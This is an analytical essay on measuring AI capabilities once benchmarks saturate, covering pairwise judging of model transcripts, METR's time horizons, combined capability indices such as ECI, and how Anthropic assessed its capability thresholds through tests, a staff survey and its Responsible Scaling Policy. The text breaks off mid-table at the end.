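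In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026) asked whether transcripts also show how capable a model is. If they do, the way a model solves easy items should predict how well it does on hard ones.

### A simulated ceiling

To check a prediction, the researchers needed models whose true level they could measure, so they recreated saturation with models that already had results on harder items. They sorted the models by release date into half-year periods, with seven or eight models in each, and used the models of one period to predict the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier period had all solved it. They then drew up to 100 saturated items, spread across four levels of difficulty, and kept only the transcripts of correct solutions, so no prediction method had access to failed attempts.

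The remaining items served as the hidden, harder test. An item response model estimated each model's ability from its results on these items, and the methods had to predict that estimate.

The study covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The science and mathematics items are mostly exam and competition questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. In coding and cybersecurity, the models use tools over many steps to complete tasks such as repairing software or finding a hidden string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. The main results cover 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026.

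The ability levels are estimates too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the estimation tools suited to large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. The main analysis has 48 models in science and mathematics but only 23 in coding and cybersecurity.

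### Four ways to read a transcript

The baseline for comparison uses scores alone. Since every solution on view is correct, the scores cannot distinguish the models, and the baseline predicts that each new model will match the average of the previous period. The four methods try to improve on this guess:

- **Countable features.** A program records the length of the text, the number of tool calls, and how often the model hedges, corrects itself or checks its work. A regression on the earlier models links these counts to ability.
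- **Embeddings.** Another model turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a regression links those numbers to ability.
- **Absolute scoring.** A language model acts as judge and rates one solution at a time from 1 to 10.
- **Pairwise judging.** The judge reads two correct solutions to the same item and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favor a particular position.

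The judge is always one of the three strongest models of the earlier period. In pairwise judging, its choices become an ability estimate in two steps. If it prefers the new model in w of n comparisons with an older one, the strength of the preference is

ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

and the new model's estimated ability is

θ_new = θ_old + ℓ / k

Here k is the judge's sensitivity, or how much its preference grows with each unit of difference in ability. The researchers estimate k from comparisons among the older models, whose levels they know. If the judge prefers the new model in 75 of 100 comparisons, ℓ is 1.07, and if k is 0.8, the new model is about 1.3 units above the older one. The researchers then average the estimates from all the older models and benchmarks, and add a prior centred on the older models' average ability.

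This method also has a ceiling. If the judge prefers the new model 100 times out of 100, the estimate is 5.8 units above the older model, no matter how much larger the real gap is.

In one example from the study, a physics question asks for the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result in a few lines, while the stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived it in about three times as much text. The pairwise judge correctly chose GLM-5.2 whichever solution came first and praised its rigor, but missed an error in the derivation, which gives the sum of two squares as 1 when it is 2. When the same judge rated the solutions separately, it gave both 6 out of 10.

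So the judge may be rewarding solutions that look careful. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the documented biases of such judges, along with a preference for the judge's own model family. Length can't be the whole explanation here, because the countable features include it and predicted much less well. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving judges a precise description of the behavior to look for and checking their verdicts against human ones. "Which model is more capable?" is a much vaguer question, and the only check on the answers is whether they fitted earlier models.

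### How large the gain is

The table shows the average squared error for the 16 target models.

| Domain | Baseline | Countable features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
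| All domains | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had about a fifth of the baseline's error, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.34. Embeddings and absolute scoring also had significantly lower squared error than the baseline. But on the researchers' main measure, which also penalises confident mistakes, only pairwise judging did significantly better than the baseline across the four domains. Within individual domains, its advantage was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

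A squared error of 0.26 means the estimates were typically off by about half a unit. In coding, the average model improved by about one unit between late 2025 and early 2026. The estimates were therefore usually accurate enough to show that a model was a full generation ahead, but not to show which of two similar models was better.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes no progress. A better guess would add the previous period's improvement to the average of the older models. The study's ability estimates allow a rough test of this guess in six of the eight combinations of domain and period. In those six, it has about a third of the baseline's squared error, and pairwise judging has about a fifth. Assuming that models will keep improving at the same rate may therefore be enough to get much of the fivefold gain. The trend can't identify a model that is far above or below it,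 which is the reason to read the transcripts.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Hamada and colleagues removed parts of the transcripts to find out where the information was. Removing the first, middle or last third usually made little difference. In coding, any single third was enough on its own to beat the baseline, while in cybersecurity only the last third was. The type of content mattered more than its position. Pairwise judging relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and, in the two domains that have them, on tool calls.

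The other methods depended less consistently on reasoning or tool calls. Removing the reasoning slightly increased the error of the embeddings in every domain except coding, while it increased the error of the countable features only in coding. Absolute scoring got significantly worse only in coding, and only when the tool calls were removed.

This is a practical problem because outside evaluators often cannot see the reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary, but a different model writes it, so a judge that read the summary would partly be judging the summariser. When OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on the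 reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to full transcripts, which would avoid most of the risk of rivals training on them.

In coding, tool calls may be an adequate substitute for reasoning. The researchers tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and hid the reasoning of every model in the comparison. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, and on all eight open models from early 2026. No other method was significantly better than the baseline for either group. The result is encouraging, but coding is the domain where the method works best. Science and mathematics transcripts contain no tool calls, so without the reasoning a judge has only the final answer and any accompanying explanation.

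An evaluator might get around this by using coding transcripts to predict ability in other subjects. In the study, transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted mathematics and science about as well as those subjects' own transcripts did, but mathematics and science transcripts predicted coding and cybersecurity no better than the baseline.

### The first reasoning models

Science and mathematics have results going back to early 2024, which allows ten tests of the method instead of four. The table gives the squared errors.

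| Target models from | Science, baseline | Science, pairwise | Mathematics, baseline | Mathematics, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten. Two of these were ties, probably because the judge's choices among the older models were too erratic to calibrate. In that case, the method falls back on its prior and repeats the baseline's prediction. In the other two, both in mathematics, the judge's verdicts made the prediction worse. For early 2026, the error grew as the judge read more items, which suggests a consistent bias rather than chance.

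The largest failure came in early 2025. Five of the eight target models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but the late-2024 models used as judges and references were not. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, with predictions for the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. If one of these reasoning models solves an item with a discrimination of 1 half the time, the prediction would give it only a 5% to 11% chance.

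Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts cut the error to 3.37, a drop that could be due to chance. So the unfamiliar text probably isn't the only cause.

The weak point is k, the judge's sensitivity, which describes how visible differences between solutions corresponded to differences in ability among the older models. Suppose the better models of late 2024 wrote tidier derivations. A reasoning model may try several approaches, express doubt and start again, and an older judge could wrongly treat this as a sign of lower ability. If the judge then prefers the reasoning model in only 50 of 100 comparisons, ℓ is 0 and the formula rates the two models as equal, even if the new one is three units ahead.

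The researchers' check would not have caught this. To estimate how uncertain a prediction is, they leave out one older model at a time and predict its level from the others. If all the older models are the same kind, the check can only show how well the method works for that kind.

Predictions from the countable features were far worse, with a squared error of 578 in mathematics, or a typical miss of about 24 units. These features include the length of the visible reasoning. The older models had little or no visible reasoning, so the regression was probably extrapolating far beyond its data.

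The error of pairwise judging grew with the time between the target models and the older reference models. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. Greater ability alone did not cause the problem, since in the main results the error did not grow as target models moved further above the strongest older model, while the errors of the other methods did. Predicting backwards to older models was about as inaccurate as predicting forwards over the same distance, so the error seems to depend on how different the models are.

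The method's accuracy recovered once it had reasoning models to calibrate on, with an error of 0.27 in mathematics for late 2025. But evaluators most need a good estimate when the first model of a new kind appears, and they then have no similar models to calibrate on. Underestimates are also more dangerous than overestimates when judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because they could make it look safely below the threshold.

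### Items that every model solves

In the main analysis, an item counted as saturated if the three strongest earlier models solved it, even if weaker models failed it. The researchers repeated the analysis with stricter definitions, the strictest of which required every older and newer model to solve the item. The table shows the error of pairwise judging as a share of the baseline's error.

| Who must solve the item | All domains | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
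|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest earlier models | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Every model in the comparison | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

On items that every model solves, the fivefold advantage shrinks to about twofold. In science it disappears, although the interval there is wide. The strict definition removes the items on which strong and weak solutions differ most. It also moves them into the harder test, which brings the models' measured levels closer together and makes the baseline's estimate more accurate. The second row is the better guide for an evaluator whose models all have perfect scores, because all of their items meet the strict definition.

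Pairwise judging worked best in coding. Even when every model solves a long task, the models can differ in the order of their steps, the mistakes they recover from and the tests they run, while a correct answer to a short science question leaves little to compare. Judging cost $55 to $105 per period, and in coding and cybersecurity about $6 worth of comparisons was enough to beat the baseline. It is therefore a cheap addition to a saturated coding test, provided that the models used for calibration are recent and work much like the new one.

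## Longer tasks and combined indices as ways to raise the ceiling

Evaluators can learn more from a saturated test by reading the model's solutions. They can also raise the ceiling by writing harder tasks, or by placing many tests on one scale so that hard tests can measure models that have saturated the easy ones. In METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues do both. They add much longer tasks to METR's suite and model a combined index that they call MCI.

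### Tasks that take a working week

METR's older suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR did not trust its measurements above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's reporting, says METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Some are also more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same article puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

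This is faster than some close observers expected. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March she suspected that her colleagues at METR might struggle to write software tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase every year. If the best horizon is now 40 hours, it would be 400 hours, or ten working weeks, a year from now, and a suite whose tasks are long enough today would need tasks ten times as long by then. The suite also needs tasks well beyond the horizon it is meant to measure, because on a curve as shallow as that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon still succeeds on about 30% of tasks that take four working weeks.

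Long tasks are hard to write because an evaluator can't make them by joining short ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new problem, so that only someone who knows the earlier steps can make sense of the next one.

Timing people on these tasks is even harder. If two experts each spent four weeks on every one of ten tasks, the work would take 3,200 hours and cost $320,000 at $100 an hour. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, cost about $100,000 in total. Researchers will therefore often have to estimate the lengths of very long tasks instead of measuring them.

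Errors in these estimates affect the trend only if they differ between short and long tasks. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 10 to 40 hours in seven months, which is two doublings of 3.5 months each. If the estimates are right for the 10-hour tasks but double the true time for the 40-hour ones, the horizon really rose from 10 to 20 hours, and the doubling time is seven months. The measured doubling time could also be too long. This would happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this, but found that other checks barely changed the doubling time.

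Part of the latest drop in the measured doubling time, to 3.6 months (about 110 days), may come from the new tasks. METR's previous change of suite had already shortened the measured doubling time, to 131 days, although changing the suite could not have made the models of 2023 to 2025 improve any faster. Progress may also have sped up, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian advise publishing diagnostic plots next to the horizons so that readers can see how well task length predicts success, and this matters more as suites grow to include longer tasks.

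### Tasks that need judgement

Developers can train models on tasks that a program can check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to show. A test suite made only of checkable tasks therefore measures models on the kinds of work where training has helped them most.

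In one METR task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people do. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". It is hard to see how a design can be above the bar without being useful, unless the bar is low. Either way, models have clearly improved over the past year.

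These results limit what we can conclude from the horizons. Suppose a research project succeeds only if the model both chooses a worthwhile experiment and writes working code for it. If it chooses well 20% of the time, its code works 90% of the time, and the two are independent, 18% of its projects succeed. Perfect code would raise that to only 20%. The model's coding scores could therefore rise to the test's ceiling while its usefulness as an independent researcher hardly changed.

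For a capability threshold such as "able to replace a human researcher", a judgement task can work as a rule-out evaluation. A model that can't design a useful evaluation is probably below the threshold, however long the software tasks it can complete. Besides meeting the usual conditions for such a test, the task must measure a skill that the threshold requires. A threshold about the speed of progress might not require this one, because a model could speed up research a great deal by doing the coding while people choose the experiments.

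Human marking also has a ceiling. Once models design evaluations about as well as the staff who score them, the staff may be able to tell a very good design from an excellent one only by building both and seeing which is more useful. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year suggests that this may happen soon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

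### How an index joins tests together

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, but there are many of them, at different levels of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, stitch them together with a statistical model, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

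expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A program fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once. No model needs a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores on more than one.

For example, models X and Y score 50% and 88% on an easy test, and models Y and Z score 12% and 50% on a hard test. If both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, X has a capability of 0 and Y has a capability of 2 logits. Y's 12% on the hard test means that its capability is 2 logits below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. Z scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4. The link through Y therefore places Z 4 logits above X, although X and Z took no test in common.

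The distance depends entirely on Y, the shared model. The table changes only Y's score on the easy test.

| Y's score on the easy test | Capability of Y | Difficulty of the hard test | Capability of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 98% | 3.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 100% | no upper limit | no upper limit | no upper limit |

If Y's score on the easy test rises from 95% to 98%, Z's estimated ability rises by about one logit, even though Z never took that test. Faulty questions cause a bigger problem. If they lower the easy test's noise ceiling to 95%, a score of 95% puts Y at the ceiling, and the link between the tests gives only a lower bound on abilities above it.

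The example also assumed that the hard test has a slope of 1, and one shared model isn't enough to check this. The same scores would put Z at 3 if the slope is 2, and at 6 if it is 0.5. A second shared model would help, but the differences to detect may be small. For example, a model W with a capability of 1 on the easy test should score about 2% on the hard test if the slope is 2, 5% if it is 1, and 8% if it is 0.5. On a test with a hundred questions, each of these scores is only three right answers from the next, a difference that luck can easily produce. The most useful shared models score in the middle on both tests, but few or no models do so when a new test is much harder than the old ones.

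For the same reason, adding a new hard benchmark to an index can change every estimate at the top. Without it, the best models get nearly full marks on most tests and differ by only a question or two. Their scores differ much only on the new benchmark, so it largely determines their order and how far they are above older models. A combined scale has no higher ceiling than its hardest test, and near the top it is roughly as reliable as that test and its links to the others.

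The subject of the new benchmark matters too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest ECI score at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Adding a hard mathematics test to the index would probably widen Astra's overall lead, while adding a hard software test could reverse it. Astra's two-point lead therefore depends partly on which tests Epoch AI has included.

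Combined indices are becoming more common. Besides METR's MCI, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) lists an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output. Such indices are useful for following many models over several years, when no single benchmark lasts that long. But they are a poor basis for a capability threshold, because a score of 166 does not correspond to any particular task until someone translates it, for example into hours of human work.

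### Twelve minutes or a working week

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this translation is badly wrong. Naam uses ECI scores to extrapolate METR's horizons to recent models, and compares the results with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

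Twelve minutes is consistent with another of OpenAI's figures, although it seems very short for agents that write much of a company's code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. A METR-style curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours (the middle of that range on a log scale) has a steepness of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.6 of Opus 4.6 on METR's suite. The curve's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 10 minutes.

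The same curve predicts success on about a fifth of tasks that take three working days. This helps explain OpenAI's announcement in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". An agent that completes one such task in five arguably meets that definition, although that success rate would be too low for a human intern.

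Naam's two ratios for OpenAI, 33 and 133, differ because they start from different models. If the internal horizon is 12 minutes in both, a ratio of 33 implies an extrapolated horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's own model, a quarter of the 26.7 hours for the best model. The smaller ratio is the fairer comparison because it sets OpenAI's model against the company's own internal results. One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could weaken the ratios of 133 and 177, but it has little bearing on 33 and 41, which each compare a company's model with its own internal results. The objection is also hard to test, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

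ECI may also be the wrong starting point, because an extrapolation from an index depends on the choice of benchmarks. If every five points went with a doubling of the horizon, for example, using Astra's mathematics score instead of its software score would make its horizon 2.3 times as long. METR's new tasks reportedly support a figure of one working week, which is more direct. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and Astra's curve is about as steep as that of Opus 4.6, Astra's 80% horizon is about 4 hours. That is still 20 times the internal figure, so replacing the index only narrows the gap.

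The third objection, which could matter more, is that some tasks are impossible. METR designs its tasks to be well specified, with clear criteria for success, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in somebody else's system. Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's internal tasks are like this. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Refitting the curve to the possible tasks alone gives an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. The 15% is invented, but even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly lower the measured horizon at high success rates. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting 99% horizons, which a few broken tasks could distort.

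| Comparison with OpenAI's internal work, at 80% success | Benchmark horizon | Internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on 1 September, extrapolated from ECI | 26.7 h | 12 min | 133 |
| OpenAI's own model, extrapolated from ECI | about 6.6 h | 12 min | 33 |
| Astra, from a 40-hour horizon at 50% | about 4 h | 12 min | 20 |
| The same, if 15% of internal tasks are impossible | about 4 h | 50 min | 5 |

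Some of the remaining gap may come from whose hours were counted. METR's hours are those of a newcomer to the project. If OpenAI's are those of its own researchers, and a newcomer needs three times as long, the ratio falls by another factor of three. Together, these corrections would remove most of the gap, but each is a guess that favors the benchmark.

There is also good evidence that part of the gap is real. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Performance inside OpenAI is also very uneven. According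 to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single horizon for "research" averages over jobs agents do well and jobs they mostly fail.

Naam is therefore right that a week-long horizon on METR's suite does not mean that a model can reliably do a week of a researcher's work. METR says much the same about its own figures, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmark results are wrong, because a model can have a 40-hour horizon on well-specified software tasks and a two-hour horizon on what employees ask of it.

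A constant gap would leave the trend intact. If the horizon on real work were always one-twentieth of the benchmark horizon, and both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would reach today's benchmark horizon in about 16 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That is four months of data from one company, which reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If employees respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks of the same length, the internal horizon rises more slowly than the agents improve. OpenAI could separate agent improvement from changes in task difficulty by running each new model on a fixed set of past internal tasks.

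## Anthropic's capability thresholds after its tests were saturated

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. Over the next year and a half, its models became too capable for most of the tests it had used to show that they were below its capability thresholds. The company relied on a staff survey instead, then on measurements of its own pace of progress, and by November 2026 on forecasts.

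### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or similar weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need these protections, but the company prepared them because it expected later models to be more likely to reach the threshold. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3, alongside Claude Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2.

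Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company did not claim to know that Opus 4 was dangerous, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

A model that passes a rule-out evaluation may or may not have crossed the threshold, and Kaplan's rule is to treat it as though it has. This makes sense when one mistake would do far more harm than the other. If releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards would do a hundred times as much harm as putting strong safeguards on a harmless one, strong safeguards are worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. The decision was also reversible, since Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was safe.

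The rule depends on safeguards that work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a reading of that document for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had missed the gap for eleven months, and it revised its past risk rating for such weapons upward.

The rule also needs a stated threshold. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although its 2023 policy promised a definition by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic had at least published the capability thresholds beyond ASL-3, so outsiders knew which capabilities it was ruling out, but not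 what it would do if it couldn't rule them out.

### Tests that stopped ruling anything out

In March 2025, Anthropic had set two of those thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. Another threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

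For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested research ability with the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified and two suites of its own. One suite has six tasks, which include training a language model, forecasting time series and writing a compiler. Opus 4.5 came close to the ceiling on most of these tests. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the automated tests. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the conclusion that "they no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy".

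Opus 4.6 far exceeded the threshold on one task, in which the model has to make a program run faster. The threshold is a 100-fold speedup. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the model's best result was 427-fold, achieved with an experimental set of tools, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. This is good evidence that the model can do at least a working week's worth of this kind of optimization. It is little evidence that the model could do a junior researcher's job, which also involves choosing what to optimize and noticing when a result is wrong.

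Opus 4.5 had also saturated most of the cybersecurity tests, and Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Opus 4.6 did the same. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so there was no stated level for new tests to check for.

Only the weapons tests were not yet saturated. To rule out that Opus 4.5 had reached the state-programme threshold, Anthropic relied mostly on an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The task was to produce text, so the trial could not show what the participants would manage in a laboratory. Opus 4.5 also came very close to the limit Anthropic had set, so the result is only weak evidence that the model was below the threshold.

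### A survey of sixteen employees

To assess the AI research threshold, Anthropic surveyed its own staff. In the Opus 4.5 survey, heavy users of the model reported a median speedup of 2x in their work and a mean of more than 3x. Anthropic would consider the model below the threshold if most respondents thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most put their speedup at less than 3x.

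The survey for Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents, who estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The median was 100%, meaning twice as much work done, and the mean was 152%. If only one person answered 700%, leaving out that answer lowers the mean to about 115%. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* confirms that this conclusion rested mainly on the survey.

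A survey of 16 people can't support a firm conclusion, even if they all agree. If 16 randomly chosen employees all said that the model could not do a junior researcher's job, up to 17% of the staff might still think it could, at 95% confidence. Under a majority rule like the one for Opus 4.5, seven of the 16 could say that the model could already replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic would still count it as below the threshold.

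The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this objection to the Opus 4.5 survey. He wrote that if even a quarter of the respondents thought the model could do the job, that would be a lot of evidence for a substantial chance that it could. He still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the thresholds for AI research, weapons and cyber capabilities. He based his confidence largely on METR's time horizons, assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests and survey, and the expectation that Opus 4.5 would not be a big jump from earlier models. With only the system card to go on, he would have been much less sure.

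Greenblatt's position is sensible, but the assumption of steady progress soon became less safe. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a case for a sudden jump with the Mythos models in 2026 when only public models are charted. Continuity from one model to the next is weakest as evidence during such a jump, which is also when a company most needs to know whether it has crossed a threshold.

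Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic write research tasks that take a person one or two weeks to complete, publish the exact survey questions, and survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two. He would also have accepted a plain statement that Anthropic could no longer judge whether its models had crossed the cyber threshold.

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when answering such questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

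The concern about calibration comes from METR's experiments. In early 2025, METR found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they thought it had made them faster. By early 2026 AI was probably speeding programmers up more, but METR (2026) considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour had changed who took part, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure. If productivity is this hard to measure in a controlled experiment, 16 people's impressions of their own productivity are unlikely to be accurate.

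One advantage of a survey over a saturated test is that staff see the model work on real projects that last for weeks, including work that can't be scored automatically. They can report specific failures, such as a badly designed experiment, and another researcher can check those reports. The 16 percentage estimates used much less of that knowledge than such reports would.

METR also objected to the question of whether a model can replace a whole researcher. AI might speed up research a great deal before any model can do that, so a company that asks only about replacement could miss an acceleration already under way.

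### A threshold based on pace

By then, Anthropic had moved to a threshold that addresses this objection. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adopted on 24 February 2026, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic dropped the separate threshold for replacing entry-level researchers in the same month that its tests failed to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

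The new threshold is closer to what Anthropic fears, though the timing of the change looks convenient. If AI development speeds up sharply, dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The company admitted that it could not yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It therefore asked for a strong argument for safety and stopped tying its thresholds to fixed safety levels.

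Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, made the definition more precise. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. The new pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

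Progress here means growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In Anthropic's example, both triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

This is a much higher bar than doubling the productivity of researchers. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the methods must improve three times as fast as before. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the next step is to assume that researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. The speedup of the methods is then the square root of the speedup of the researchers, so they would have to work nine times as fast. With Anthropic's example figures, the overall pace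 for a researcher speedup of u is:

pace = (1 + √u) / 2

The table applies this formula to what Anthropic's staff have reported.

| Source of the estimate | Speedup of researchers | Speedup of methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
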